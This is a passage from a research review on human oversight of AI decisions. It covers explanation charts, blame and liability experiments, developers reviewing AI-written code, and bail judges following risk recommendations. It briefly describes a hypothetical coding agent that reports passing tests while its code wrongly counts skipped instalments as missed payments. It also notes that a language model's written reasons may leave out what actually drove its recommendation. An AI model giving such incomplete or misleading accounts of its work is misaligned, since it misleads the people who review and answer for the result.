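Some participants saw charts with the labels rearranged so that the least important variables seemed to matter most. They had less confidence in the model than the other participants did, but considered it about as ready for release. Few in either group mentioned any suspicions. People with more experience of machine learning read the charts more accurately and were more reluctant to release the model.

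Everyone in the study worked with a tool, so the study doesn't show that the tools made anyone worse at finding problems. The four people who noticed the strange ages might have missed them without a chart. People also read the GAM charts more accurately than the SHAP charts, so a better tool can help.

The percentages describe two tools in 2020 and may not apply to current ones. Overconfidence seems more lasting. In a follow-up with seven practitioners, *From Discovery to Adoption* calls self-described experts "perpetual intermediates" who could still benefit from regular teaching about these methods.

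### Explanations at the moment of decision

A consultant with a customer waiting is unlikely to study an explanation for as long as a data scientist would. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) reports that participants often spent very little time on explanations, especially when the AI's suggestion matched what they already thought. Skimming is an understandable way to save time, but it makes people least likely to notice a mistake they share with the model. A consultant who already distrusted self-employed borrowers would see "refuse", feel confirmed and never find the zeros. Participants who knew little about AI were also easily persuaded to abandon a correct choice for a misleading suggestion.

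An explanation may also make people feel that a result is theirs when it isn't. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) warns of "customisation bias", in which users trust an output too much because they mistakenly think it reflects their own knowledge or input. Suppose the bank let the consultant set a slider to "cautious" or "normal". She might feel that she had shaped the score, even though the slider changed neither the definition of default nor the treatment of missing income. If researchers asked her how far the decision was her own, she might give it a high rating because of that mistaken impression.

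The survey also notes that one system's explanations made users more confident, while another's made them doubt their conclusions. Greater confidence isn't necessarily an improvement. The consultant should become less confident when she sees five months of zero income, and more confident when every figure matches his account.

### Reasons written by a language model

SHAP at least calculates its numbers from the model's behaviour. A language model can explain its recommendation in ordinary words, but it produces the explanation in the same way as its other text, with no guarantee that it describes what led to the recommendation. The small lender's general-purpose model might write that it refused the courier because of irregular income, when his postcode had made the difference.

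Such a paragraph can still help the consultant check the case. If it mentions irregular income, she can look at the applicant's bank statements. If they confirm this, and she thinks it makes him a bad risk, she has her own reason to refuse him and can own the decision, however the model reached its recommendation. But an investigator who wants to know whether the model discriminated by postcode can't rely on a paragraph that leaves the postcode out. The lender would have to change the postcode on many applications and see whether the recommendations changed.

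An explanation's tone also influenced people's decisions in *Do Expressions Change Decisions?* (2025), which tested explanations that language models had written in different tones for recommending films, forming opinions and predicting whether offenders would commit another crime. The effect depended on the AI's role, and older users were more susceptible. If a confident paragraph and a hesitant one report the same facts about the courier, the consultant has the same grounds for refusing him, but the tone may change her decision. Citations seemed to have a similar effect on the dermatologists who used CORA.

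### Whether explanations move blame

Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues (2022) argue in *The Conflict Between Explainable and Accountable Decision-Making Algorithms* that explanations could make it harder to hold people responsible for what an algorithm does, although developers often say they will make it easier. The paper focuses on explanations that a system gives after a decision, such as a list of the factors that mattered most or a description of what would have changed the result.

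Their argument starts from the idea that people assign blame based on the reasons behind an action. If an algorithm seems to give reasons, people may think it acted on them and blame it as they would blame a person. Explanations can also make it seem that the person who was refused had control over the outcome. If the bank tells the courier that he would have got the loan with €300 more a month, the refusal may look like his own fault. Because developers choose what an explanation shows, they could exploit both effects to hide their part in the decision, much as the department chair hid behind a committee.

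Lima and colleagues mention professionals such as the consultant only in passing, noting that users may absorb responsibility from developers because they are close to the harmful decision. This is essentially Elish's point about crumple zones, and it doesn't depend on explanations.

An explanation can, however, legitimately make the consultant more responsible. While her screen shows only "refuse", she can't know about the zeros. If it shows five months without income and lets her correct them, she has both knowledge and control, so her supervisor can fairly ask why she did nothing. The data scientist is no less responsible for choosing the zeros. Doctors may already think about this. *Understanding the Impact of Physicians' Legal Considerations on XAI Systems* (2025), based on interviews with ten physicians, suggests that they are likely to combine an explanation with everything else around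 them to work out the legal and medical consequences of using a recommendation.

Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha, three of the four researchers who made the 2022 argument, tested part of it in *Blaming Humans and Machines* (2023), which reports three experiments with a total of 1,153 people. In the first, participants read about Taylor, a junior software developer whose job application an AI system rejected. Depending on the version, the system gave no explanation, or explained that it had rejected her because she lacked experience or because she was a woman. Participants rated how much blame the AI, its developer and the company using it deserved. The other two experiments were about a hospital whose AI classed a patient as non-critical. After an eight-hour wait, the patient either received medication or died.

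Across the three experiments, an ordinary explanation had no detectable effect on how much people blamed the AI, the developer or the user. A discriminatory explanation increased blame for the developer and, to a smaller extent, the user, but not for the AI. People therefore responded to what an explanation revealed, not to its presence alone. Lima and colleagues recognise that this gives developers a reason to hide a discriminatory explanation behind a harmless one.

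The experiments also provide evidence against the fear that people will blame a developer less if they can blame the machine. Participants who thought the AI was a proper target of blame tended to blame its developer slightly more.

But a large part of the 2022 argument remains untested. Participants didn't rate how much blame Taylor herself deserved, although "lacked experience" might make a rejection seem like the applicant's fault. The user was always an organisation and the AI made the decision alone, so the results can't show how people would judge a consultant who saw an explanation and then confirmed a refusal. Lima and colleagues mention an earlier study in which people blamed users less when a machine explained its mistake, which is the opposite of blame moving to users.

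Newer experiments on blame give only indirect evidence on this question. In one experiment from *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), participants judged a story in which an AI chose a harmful way to reach a user's harmless goal. They blamed the AI more than the user, but the experiment had only one version of the story, so it can't show whether an explanation would have changed how they assigned blame.

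*Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026) compares how mock jurors divide fault for harm involving generative AI before and after the researchers rule out assigning any to the AI. This design is relevant to the worry about people like the courier because it can show whom people blame once they can't blame the machine. Researchers could combine this procedure with different explanations, such as one that the courier should have earned more and another that mentions the zeros.

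### Explanations and felt responsibility

Onlookers' blame is also a poor guide to how professionals themselves feel. *AI Perceptions, Professional Identity, and AI-Supported Clinical Decisions* offers slightly more direct evidence. In one part of the study, 68 clinicians each rated one of three medical AI scenarios. One scenario scored lower on explainability, but responsibility ratings were high for all three and didn't differ significantly. With about 23 clinicians per scenario, the study could reliably detect only large differences. The scenarios also described different tools, so they varied in more than explainability.

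None of these experiments compared how responsible professionals felt for a decision when they received the same recommendation with and without an explanation. The bank could run this comparison with its own consultants once it let them override the model. It could choose at random who saw explanations and plant an error in a few practice files. A week later, it could ask the consultants how responsible they felt for their decisions and why they made them. If those who saw explanations felt more responsible but were no better at finding errors or giving reasons, the explanations would not have increased ownership.

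Some doctors doubt that they need explanations at all. *Building a house without foundations?* is an interview study of intensive-care staff in 24 countries. Most of them thought evidence that a tool was helpful and safe mattered far more than an explanation of how it worked. They pointed out that they didn't understand many of their other machines either, and said they would combine the tool's output with other information about the patient.

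This is a good reply to anyone who thinks a doctor must understand a model's inner workings to own her decision. She can defend using the tool with evidence from trials, and defend her treatment of this patient with her own observations. Urbanside's chest radiologists did much the same when they returned to the scan. The reply is weaker when the professional has no evidence besides the model's output. The model's general accuracy may justify the bank's decision to use it, but doesn't explain why the bank refused this particular courier.

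An explanation also can't give professionals power they lack. Physicians in *Patients' and Physicians' Perceptions of AI Integration in Prostate Cancer Diagnosis* accepted that responsibility is ultimately theirs, but said they have no control over how AI systems work. They can at least reject a recommendation. A consultant at Main Finance couldn't have approved a refused loan even if a perfect explanation had shown her exactly why the refusal was wrong.

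## Software work when the task shifts from writing to reviewing

Unlike Main Finance's consultants, software developers can reject or rewrite anything an AI system gives them. But many developers now write much less code themselves and spend more time reviewing code that an AI system wrote. Researchers can follow this shift unusually closely because developers' tools record who proposed each change to a program, who commented on it and who approved it.

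Suppose the courier's bank decides to let borrowers skip one instalment a year. Before AI, a product manager, who decides what a program should do for its users, described the feature. A developer wrote the code and opened a pull request, which is a proposal to add her changes to the shared program. A colleague read the changes, asked about anything odd, and approved them before she merged them. If something broke on a Saturday night, the engineer on call could phone either the developer or her colleague.

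Now the developer gives the description to a coding agent, an AI system that plans changes, edits files and runs tests by itself. The agent writes the code in four minutes and reports that the tests pass. She looks over the code and opens a pull request. A second AI system reviews it, her colleague approves it without comment, and she merges it. The code records each skipped instalment as a missed payment, so borrowers who accepted the bank's offer get letters threatening debt collection. The engineer on call finds the developer's name on the change and phones her, but she never read that part of the code closely.

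When a developer wrote the code herself, at least one person understood it, and a second had usually read it. Now that developers review code written by AI, two people put their names to a change that possibly neither understands.

### Where developers draw the line

Choudhuri, Bird and colleagues (2026), in *You Shall Not Pass!*, asked developers at Microsoft where they wanted AI to play the biggest role in their work over the next one to three years, and what they didn't want it to handle. They emailed 8,000 developers and analysed answers from 448, which they split into 1,535 responses about particular tasks. Three language models then sorted the responses by the most autonomy the developer would accept, and two researchers who checked a sample largely agreed with the results. The scale had five levels:

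1. The developer does the task without AI.
2. AI makes suggestions, and the developer does the work.
3. AI does the work, but it takes effect only when the developer approves it.
4. AI decides and acts unless the developer vetoes it.
5. AI decides and acts on its own.

Developers accepted at most level 3 in 74% of responses, level 4 in 10% and level 5 in 16%. They were most protective of design, planning, mentoring and communication, where they typically wanted only suggestions.

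The developers also rated how accountable they felt for each task, how strongly they identified with it and how demanding it was. Those who felt more accountable were less willing to let AI produce the work at all. If 60% of developers with an average sense of accountability would allow it, roughly 55% of those one standard deviation above average would. Accountability had no clear effect on whether they would let AI go ahead without their approval, where identity and demands mattered more. If a developer identified with a task one standard deviation more strongly, acceptance would fall from 26% overall to about 22%, while a more demanding task would raise it to about 30%.

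These effects are modest. The factors Choudhuri and colleagues measured together explained about 7% of the variation in how much autonomy developers accepted, while other differences between developers explained about 42%. Still, developers were more willing to give up the final say on demanding tasks, which is a little worrying because those may be the tasks where their judgement is most useful.

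Developers accepted more AI autonomy in testing and security work than in writing code, but they wanted to keep control of code review. One developer explained that approving a change "puts my name on it". But if AI writes both the code and the tests, a developer who approves the code because it passed those tests has added little judgement of her own.

### What product managers won't hand over

In *Product Manager Practices for Delegating Work to Generative AI*, Ulloa, Butler and colleagues (2025) studied product managers at Microsoft, who work at the start of the software development process. They surveyed 885 product managers, obtained usage records for 731 of them and interviewed 15. Among product managers who didn't manage staff, 62% used generative AI daily or almost daily, most often to draft or refine documents.

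The study's subtitle, "Accountability must not be delegated to non-human actors", comes from one respondent's written answer. Ulloa and colleagues looked for themes in such answers and didn't count how many product managers agreed. Others expressed similar views, including one who had handed a newsletter over to AI and described the AI as "now responsible but I am still accountable". The AI wrote the newsletter, but it went out under the manager's name, and the manager expected to be judged for its mistakes.

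When deciding what to delegate to AI, product managers considered whether a task was central to their professional identity, who would answer for the result, and how using AI would make them feel or how it would look to colleagues. They readily delegated formatting and meeting summaries. A former journalist didn't want to dilute their voice by letting AI write for them.

Accepting accountability didn't always lead to checking. In the survey, 67% said they were aware of problems such as bias and misinformation in these tools, but only 49% said they regularly did anything about them. One product manager complained about having to fix AI-written work that colleagues had passed on without revising, even though those colleagues may have been the ones accountable for it.

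### Twice as many changes

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their productivity, measured in merged pull requests, within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analysed the company's records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. By the end of that period, the company attributed about 90% of its pull requests to AI.

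| Measure | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer each month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Share with a review by a human other than the author | 89% | 68% |
| Share with a written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| Share with an automated AI review | 19% | 84% |
| Share merged | 91% | 85% |

Output per developer reached 2.09 times its earlier level. AI may not account for the whole increase, because the company didn't choose at random who used it and other things changed in the same period. He and colleagues' main estimate, which adjusts for company-wide changes, is that AI use raised a developer's output to about 1.46 times its previous level.

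The company's total number of pull requests grew even faster, to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, while the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5 times. For every 100 pull requests in early 2025, there were about 310 in April 2026. The number that no colleague reviewed therefore rose from about 11 to 99. The number that received a human comment also rose, from about 39 to 65, but more slowly than the total.

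The reviewers don't seem to have been especially lenient with AI. When He and colleagues compared pull requests of similar size by the same author in the same month, those labelled as AI-written were as likely as the others to get a human review. After the target was set, they also received about 9% more comments and took about 20% longer to merge once a human had started reviewing them.

Records from other projects give similarly mixed evidence. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 224 organisations. Colleagues reviewed about 80% of pull requests without traceable AI use, and the median gap between these and AI pull requests was 8.1 percentage points. Weighting the figures by contributor removed the gap, which suggests that a few prolific people accounted for much of it. The review rate for "fleet operators", apparently people who run many agents,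 fell below 30%. But it had been only about 50% in early 2024, before agents were in use, so some of these people were already working with little review.

*How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) reports that pull requests from four of the five agents it examined drew more comments on average than those by humans, although agents' pull requests merged faster. They may have merged faster because people give agents smaller, better-defined tasks.

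In the open-source projects in *On Autopilot?* (2026), most pull requests written by a human with AI closed without an explicit review. About two-thirds came from people who weren't "owners" of the code, a term that describes their position in the project, not whether they stood behind the change. Projects approved AI-assisted work from contributors with low ownership faster and with less scrutiny than work from core members, while the reverse was true for pull requests written without AI. The lighter scrutiny is troubling because newcomers are less likely to know how a change could affect the rest of the program.

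### Why flat revert rates don't settle the matter

Developers can undo a bad change with another pull request, called a revert. At the company in He and colleagues' study, the share of pull requests that were reverts stayed roughly flat, declining slightly. This is good evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, but it doesn't show that people reviewed the code carefully.

A fault leads to a revert only if somebody notices it. Borrowers who receive a wrongful letter may pay up without complaining, and a security hole may go unnoticed for years. When developers notice a fault, they may repair it with a new change instead of undoing the old one. At the April 2026 level of AI use, He and colleagues estimate, bug fixes per developer had grown 2.6 times, compared with 1.8 times for all pull requests. They couldn't tell whether the extra fixes dealt with old faults or new ones. Somewhat reassuringly,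 in the two weeks after an AI-written change was merged, its author was no more likely to open a bug fix in the same part of the code base than a new feature.

Even a serious decline in review might barely change the revert rate. Suppose 10 in every 100 changes contain a fault, and reviewers used to catch six of these but now catch three. If developers revert one in ten of the faulty changes that get through and repair or overlook the rest, the three extra faults raise the revert rate by only 0.3 percentage points. A shift towards safer changes could easily hide that increase.

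The revert rate could also stay flat because the agents make few mistakes or the automated reviewers catch them. Customers would be happy with that, but we still couldn't tell from the revert rate whether a person had understood the changes. The merge rate is no more useful, because a reviewer who approves everything will keep it high.

An approval without comments is also ambiguous, because the colleague may have read every line and found nothing to raise, or may have approved the code without reading it properly. The company could test how carefully its reviewers read by planting harmless faults in a few pull requests and counting how many they catch.

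### Looking for faults in the wrong place

For *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) first interviewed 12 regular users of AI, several of whom admitted to accepting work they hadn't properly evaluated. Then, in a laboratory, they had 36 people with at least basic knowledge of Python use a coding agent for six short tasks each. The agent's code was correct in two tasks. In two others, it contained planted faults and failed an automatic check, and a comment pointed out the problem. In the remaining two, it contained planted faults but passed the check. According to the instructions, the check covered only basic functionality.

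Participants fixed the hidden fault in 28 of the 71 tasks with usable results. In 34 of the other 43 (79%), they rated their confidence that the code met all the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5.

Most participants had tried to check. In 65 of the 71 tasks, they did something beyond the compulsory check, but often they only ran the supplied example again or asked the agent to check its own work. In 40 tasks, they examined a risk connected to the requirements, and in 35 they produced evidence that could have exposed the fault. They recognised it in 30 of those and fixed it in 26. (They fixed the other two faults in other ways.)

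In a billing task, for example, the program was supposed to subtract refunds but ignored them. Testing a €50 charge followed by a €50 refund would reveal the error, because the program would give a balance of €50 instead of zero, but testing a cancelled charge would not. The participant had to think of refunds to come up with the right test.

Participants' ratings of their own thoroughness were a better guide to whether they had caught the hidden fault than their confidence was. They rated their checking 4.14 out of 5 on average when they caught the fault and 3.49 when they missed it. They also spent 10.8 minutes on the tasks where they caught it and 5.8 on the others, although some of the extra time probably went into fixing the fault.

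A visible failure may have made people more careful for a short while. They fixed 12 of 24 hidden faults in the task right after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. This fits the earlier finding that people pay less attention to a machine that keeps working. However, the second group included only six people, so Dissanayake and colleagues treat the result as suggestive.

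The success rate ranged from 8% to 75% depending on the task, and one participant said the tasks felt too low-stakes to deserve much effort, so the overall rate of 39% is not an estimate of how well professional developers review code. The gap between confidence and performance is more useful, because developers who missed a fault may sincerely say they checked the code when their company asks.

### What developers say and what they check

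Most of Microsoft's developers wanted AI's work to wait for their approval, while at He and colleagues' company almost a third of pull requests had no human review except perhaps the author's own. This doesn't show that developers act against their stated preference, because the findings come from different people at different companies and concern different kinds of approval. The survey was about approval by the developer using the AI, whereas the logs record reviews by a colleague. If a developer spends an hour reading the agent's code before she opens a pull request, the review figures don't include that work.

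The logs therefore can't show how carefully the first reader checked. That check matters more because, in the logs, the second reader is often missing or silent. The laboratory results suggest that the check can fail even when the person is confident in it.

Self-reports can also be inaccurate. Ulloa and colleagues compared how often product managers said they used AI with records of their queries to Microsoft's Copilot and found a correlation of only 0.37. Some of the mismatch may come from the managers' use of other tools, but if people are imprecise about how often they use AI, they may be at least as imprecise about how well they check its output.

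Developers who say that approving code puts their name on it are accepting accountability, but ownership also requires being able to give reasons. One of Dissanayake and colleagues' participants understood what the code was supposed to produce but "not all of the implementation", and accepted it after running some tests. That person could explain the code's purpose but not every choice in it.

Choudhuri and colleagues warn of "deferred answerability", in which companies automate the review steps and developers look closely at the code only after something has gone wrong. They draw on older research suggesting that people think more carefully when they know before making a decision that they will have to answer for it, and tend to defend what they did when they find out only afterwards. They recommend making developers answer for how they reviewed a change as well as for whether it worked.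 Their survey didn't test this remedy, but making developers answer for their reviews would at least give the bank's developer a reason to read the code before Saturday night.

### Setting goals, testing and explaining

If developers no longer write most of the code, they need another way to know it well enough to take responsibility for it. Reading all of it is one way, but it can be miserable work. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) describes four workshops in which people from psychology and computer science checked an AI system's grading of student tests. Participants had 20 minutes to check 82 answers, or about 15 seconds for each. Many tried to check every test and found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to look for the kinds of mistakes the AI tended to make, or to concentrate on borderline grades.

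Participants wanted a clear role, insight into how the AI worked, a meaningful contribution, and contact with other people doing the same job. Faas and colleagues relate these wishes to a model from work-design research, which studies how the content and organisation of jobs affect workers. According to this model, good work is stimulating, lets people build mastery, gives them autonomy, connects them with others and makes tolerable demands. The workshops do not show whether meeting these wishes helps reviewers catch more errors, but a reviewer who hates the job is unlikely to keep doing it carefully for years.

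Product managers and developers both wanted to keep setting goals, which is stimulating work. Setting a goal lets them keep ownership only of what the goal covers. The bank's product manager can own the decision to let borrowers skip an instalment, but if her description didn't say how to record a skipped instalment, she doesn't own the decision to count it as a missed payment. She could own more by specifying more, although at some point she would be doing much of the developer's old job.

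Testing has the best evidence behind it, provided a person decides what to test. In the laboratory, 26 of the 28 successful fixes followed a check aimed at a particular risk. A developer who asks what happens to someone who skips an instalment has to understand both the goal and how the code might fail to meet it. That developer learns more than one who runs 40 tests written by the agent, even if all 40 pass.

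Explaining the code may help too. The seed sorters who studied their machine's images to answer managers' questions came to regard its advice as partly their own. A bank could ask the developer to take five minutes to explain a change to a colleague before merging it. If the developer couldn't say what happens to a skipped instalment, they would both know to check that part of the code. This would also restore some of the contact between colleagues that silent approvals have removed. However, none of these software studies tested the idea, and a developer could give a fluent explanation copied from the agent.

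All three tasks depend on knowledge that developers have traditionally gained by writing code. In Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, beginners fixed 17% of hidden faults, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%. The experiment included only six beginners and seven advanced programmers, so the exact figures are unreliable, but the direction is plausible. Choudhuri and colleagues argue that companies should keep some entry-level work as practice, even if AI could do it faster. A company that gives all its easy programming to agents may save money at first, but within ten years it may have nobody able to review the agents' work.

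### When mistakes can't be undone

Light review is more reasonable in software than in other professions because developers can run a program thousands of times before anyone uses it, often learn within hours that a change has failed, and can usually restore the previous version. Suppose one change in 100 contains a serious fault and a review catches 40% of them. If an uncaught fault costs €200 to undo, a review saves an average of €0.80. If it costs €20,000 and nobody can undo it, the same review saves an average of €80. A review that takes €15 of a developer's time is therefore worth doing only in the second case.

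Some software mistakes are permanent. A developer can restore old code but can't make a customer's leaked medical records private again. Doctors and loan consultants face this problem more often. A surgeon can't undo an operation, and a bank learns slowly, if at all, which of its loan decisions were wrong.

The finding that people can check a result, feel confident and still miss the fault probably also applies in these professions, since it agrees with the experiments on doctors. The problem may be worse there, because visible failures seemed to prompt closer checking in the laboratory, and a consultant whose mistakes take years to surface sees few of them. But a doctor with a patient in front of her may take more care than a volunteer doing a low-stakes programming exercise.

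The growth in reviewers' workload applies less widely, because AI can triple the number of changes to a program but not the number of patients with a broken leg. Review becomes a bottleneck where AI produces more items that need approval, as it might with insurance letters or legal documents, or where an employer responds to faster work by giving each person more cases.

The software company's finding that reverts didn't rise is the result that transfers least well to other fields. A hospital that adopted AI and saw no rise in corrected diagnoses over the next few months would have learned very little, because many of the mistakes wouldn't have come to light yet. It would do better to have a second doctor diagnose a random sample of cases without seeing the AI's answer, before anyone acted on the first diagnosis.

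## Court records, liability studies and cases on the cost of overruling

An employer can let its staff override an AI system and still leave them afraid to do it. Suppose the courier's bank gives its consultant an override button. If she approves his loan against the system's advice and he defaults, her supervisor will want to know why she ignored it. If she refuses him and he would have repaid, nobody will find out. She may therefore confirm the refusal even if she is convinced it's a mistake.

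### Following advice that seems wrong

*Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2022) describes this problem with a mathematical model. A decision-maker gets a recommendation and then chooses between a safe action, such as refusing a loan, and a risky one, such as granting it. The information in the recommendation changes what she believes about the applicant. The recommendation also discourages her from disagreeing, because the model assumes that she loses more from an error made against the recommendation than from the same error made in line with it.

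Let c_I be the cost of refusing someone who would have repaid, c_II the cost of lending to someone who defaults, and p the probability of default, given everything she knows (including the system's advice). If she cares only about the bank's money, she should lend up to the bank's break-even risk, c_I / (c_I + c_II), which is about 9% with costs of €900 and €9,000. If the system has recommended refusal, a default costs her an extra amount, Δ, in trouble or regret. She then lends only when

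$$p \leq \frac{c_I}{c_I + c_{II} + \Delta}$$

Suppose she knows the zeros in the courier's file are false and puts his risk of default at 5%. She thinks the system is wrong, since lending to him would earn the bank 0.95 × €900 − 0.05 × €9,000 = €405 on average. But if a default on a loan she approved against advice would feel twice as bad to her as an ordinary default, Δ is €9,000. Her threshold then falls to 900 / 18,900, or 4.8%, so she refuses him. With the same beliefs but no recommendation, she would have approved the loan.

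Only a large penalty would change her mind about a customer this safe. For a customer with a risk of 8.5%, still just low enough to be worthwhile for the bank, any penalty above about €690 would be enough. The fear of overruling should therefore matter most in close cases, where her own knowledge of the customer might have decided the outcome.

McLaughlin and Spiess show that a bigger penalty makes people follow recommendations at least as often and never improves results for the employer. A recommendation can even be worse than none. For example, if the system uses only information the consultant has already read in the file, its recommendation adds nothing new but still makes her afraid to disagree.

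One suggested remedy is for the system to withhold its recommendation when the prediction is uncertain. The bank could show no recommendation for anyone who scores between 5% and 12%, which would include the courier. Withholding information would normally make decisions worse, but here it could improve them, because nobody could accuse the consultant of ignoring advice she never received. The remedy wouldn't work if her supervisor came to treat a missing recommendation as a warning.

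The penalty can also come from the consultant herself. McLaughlin and Spiess derive the same behaviour from loss aversion, the tendency to mind a loss more than one enjoys an equal gain. If she treats the system's advice as her starting point, a loss she could have avoided by following it hurts more. A bank has less control over how she feels about defaults than over how it reviews them.

### Bail judges in Kentucky

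This model is hard to test on real decisions because a recommendation usually arrives with new information. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) studies a case in which the recommendation added little new information. Judges in Kentucky decide whether defendants must post money to leave jail before trial. In early 2011, court officers were already calculating a risk score for each defendant and could tell the judge over the phone whether it was low, moderate or high. In June 2011, a new law recommended release without money bail for everyone with a low or moderate score. The calculation stayed the same, and judges could override the recommendation by giving a reason as short as "flight risk".

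Judges already had access to the risk levels, so the law should not have changed their decisions if recommendations matter only as information. But if recommendations mean that some mistakes have less serious consequences for judges, judges should have become more lenient towards low-risk and moderate-risk defendants.

Albright used about 131,000 cases from March 2011 to June 2013 to compare the change in lenient decisions for defendants who got a recommendation with the change for high-risk defendants, who got none. Lenient decisions rose by 50%, and by about 40% for moderate-risk defendants just below the high-risk cut-off.

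The law also required judges to consider the risk level, which had been optional, so part of the rise could come from judges who hadn't used the scores before. Albright estimates that judges had already used the scores in about 80% of cases. After allowing for the rest, she puts the effect of the recommendation itself at 30–40% for borderline cases. Lenient decisions rose by about 15 percentage points even for people accused of minor offences who had no risk factors, whom any judge would have recognised as low-risk.

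This is good evidence that a recommendation can change decisions without changing beliefs, but weaker evidence about why. Albright's explanation is that the law protected judges from blame, since a judge who released someone who then committed a crime could point to the legislature. But she had no measure of blame. Some judges may have thought they ought to respect the law's advice, or found it easier to agree than to give a reason. On the website of the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, Albright says more cautiously that the results fit a change in "the cost of certain decisions", which would include the effort of giving a reason as well as the blame.

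The cut-off also reflected a value judgement of the kind that worries Zeiser. About 90% of defendants qualified for the lenient recommendation, although judges had been lenient in only 32% of cases. A judge who followed the recommendation was partly applying the legislature's view of how much risk is acceptable, though she could read the law and knew whose view it was.

*Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* reports that bail judges up for re-election were much more likely to follow a recommendation to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote, and returned to their usual behaviour shortly afterwards. The rates at which defendants committed new offences or missed court changed little. The algorithm presumably didn't become more convincing before elections, so the pattern fits a fear of being blamed. It would also fit judges wanting to look tough before an election,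 whatever the algorithm recommended.

Making people more reluctant to overrule an algorithm might sometimes improve decisions. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2022) found that 90% of the bail judges in the study did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. McLaughlin and Spiess's model assumes that people use their own knowledge well, and most of these judges apparently didn't. A penalty for overruling would have prevented many of their mistakes, but it would also have discouraged the other 10% from overruling.

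Recommendations don't always have large effects on later outcomes, either. A brief from the American Constitution Society (2018) found that reforms in Kentucky and Virginia built around risk assessments had little or no impact on incarceration rates, and that judges varied greatly in how closely they followed the tools. This is consistent with Albright, who studied the first bail decision. Some defendants can pay money bail and go home, so a judge can stop requiring it from them without changing who is in jail.

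### Being seen to rely on a machine

Worrying about other people's opinions can also make someone rely on a machine too little. Almog (2025), in *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns*, asked 220 people to identify the objects in 50 blurred pictures. After each answer, they saw a recommendation from an AI system they knew was right 85% of the time and could switch to it. A $5 bonus depended only on whether their final answer in one randomly chosen round was correct.

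Everyone had to join a short video call at the end to learn whether they had won a bonus. Almog told half of them that he or a colleague would also use the call to review how often they had switched to the AI's answer, compared with the average participant. When the AI disagreed with them, this group switched about 72% of the time, compared with 79% in the other group. Their final accuracy was also lower, at 78.2% instead of 80.9%. They gave up some of their chance of a bonus to look less dependent on the AI to a stranger they would never meet again.

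The effect is small, and an exploratory analysis found it only among participants who weren't white, so it needs to be replicated. If it holds up, different kinds of monitoring at the bank could have opposite effects. A supervisor who investigates every default that followed an override gives the consultant a reason to agree with the system. A weekly chart of how often each consultant agrees with the system could lead her to disagree more often, though neither practice gives her new information about her customers.

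### How mock jurors judge an override

The model's central assumption is that people get more blame for an error made against a system's advice. Researchers have tested this by asking members of the public to act as jurors. In a study led by Michael Bernstein, described in Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025), more than 1,300 people read about a radiologist who was being sued for missing a brain bleed or a cancer. The researchers varied what the participants learned about an AI system that had examined the same images. AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* gives the share who sided with the patient:

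| What participants learned | Brain bleed | Cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about AI | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| The AI missed it too | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| The AI missed it too, and 1% of its all-clears are wrong | 34.0% | 56.4% |
| The AI flagged it | 72.9% | 78.7% |
| The AI flagged it, and half of its flags are false alarms | 48.8% | 73.1% |

A radiologist who missed a bleed that the AI had flagged fared about 17 percentage points worse than one who worked without AI, which is the extra blame that McLaughlin and Spiess assume. There is less evidence of the protection from blame that Albright describes. A radiologist whose AI also missed the bleed fared only 6 points better than one without AI, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But with about 130 people in each group, the study could have failed to detect a moderate amount of protection.

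The extra blame may be fair, because a flag gives the radiologist a reason to look again at a particular scan and so a better chance of finding the bleed. Participants also seem to have considered how reliable the flags were. Those who knew that half of the AI's flags were false alarms blamed the radiologist in the brain-bleed case no more than people who had heard nothing about AI. A hospital that keeps no record of its system's error rates may therefore deprive its radiologists of a useful defence.

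When a radiologist looks at the scan also affects whether people blame him for a missed diagnosis. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* describes a follow-up published in March 2026, in which 282 people read about a radiologist who missed a bleed that the AI had flagged. When he had looked at the scan only once, after seeing the flag, nearly 75% thought he had failed in his duty. When he had looked both before and after seeing it, 53% thought so, even though he had missed the bleed twice and the patient suffered the same harm.

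Urbanside's radiologists worked in this order, so the routine that let them form their own judgement might also help them in court. But it takes time, and a record of two looks doesn't prove that either was careful.

Jurors might react differently if the AI recommends something unusual. Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021), in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, tested this with a story about a doctor who gives a cancer patient either a standard or a non-standard dose of chemotherapy, with or against an AI system's advice. The decision harms the patient, and participants rate how reasonable it was on a scale from 1 to 7. Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, repeated the experiment in the United States and extended it to Germany.

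Among 1,202 American adults, the standard dose scored an average of 5.45 when the AI had recommended it and 5.03 when the AI had recommended the other dose. The non-standard dose scored 5.16 with the AI's support and 4.74 without it. The AI's agreement therefore raised the score by 0.42 points whichever dose the doctor gave, and choosing the standard dose raised it by 0.29. When the AI recommends the non-standard dose, the doctor can get only one of these advantages, which explains why Tacconelli and colleagues found no meaningful difference between accepting and rejecting such advice.

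In Germany, judges rely heavily on medical experts appointed by the court, so doctors' opinions matter more than a jury's. The 248 German doctors in the study also rated the doctor as less reasonable for rejecting standard-care advice (5.31) than for accepting it (6.03). The study had no version without AI, so it can't show whether agreeing with the AI protects doctors or disagreeing with it exposes them.

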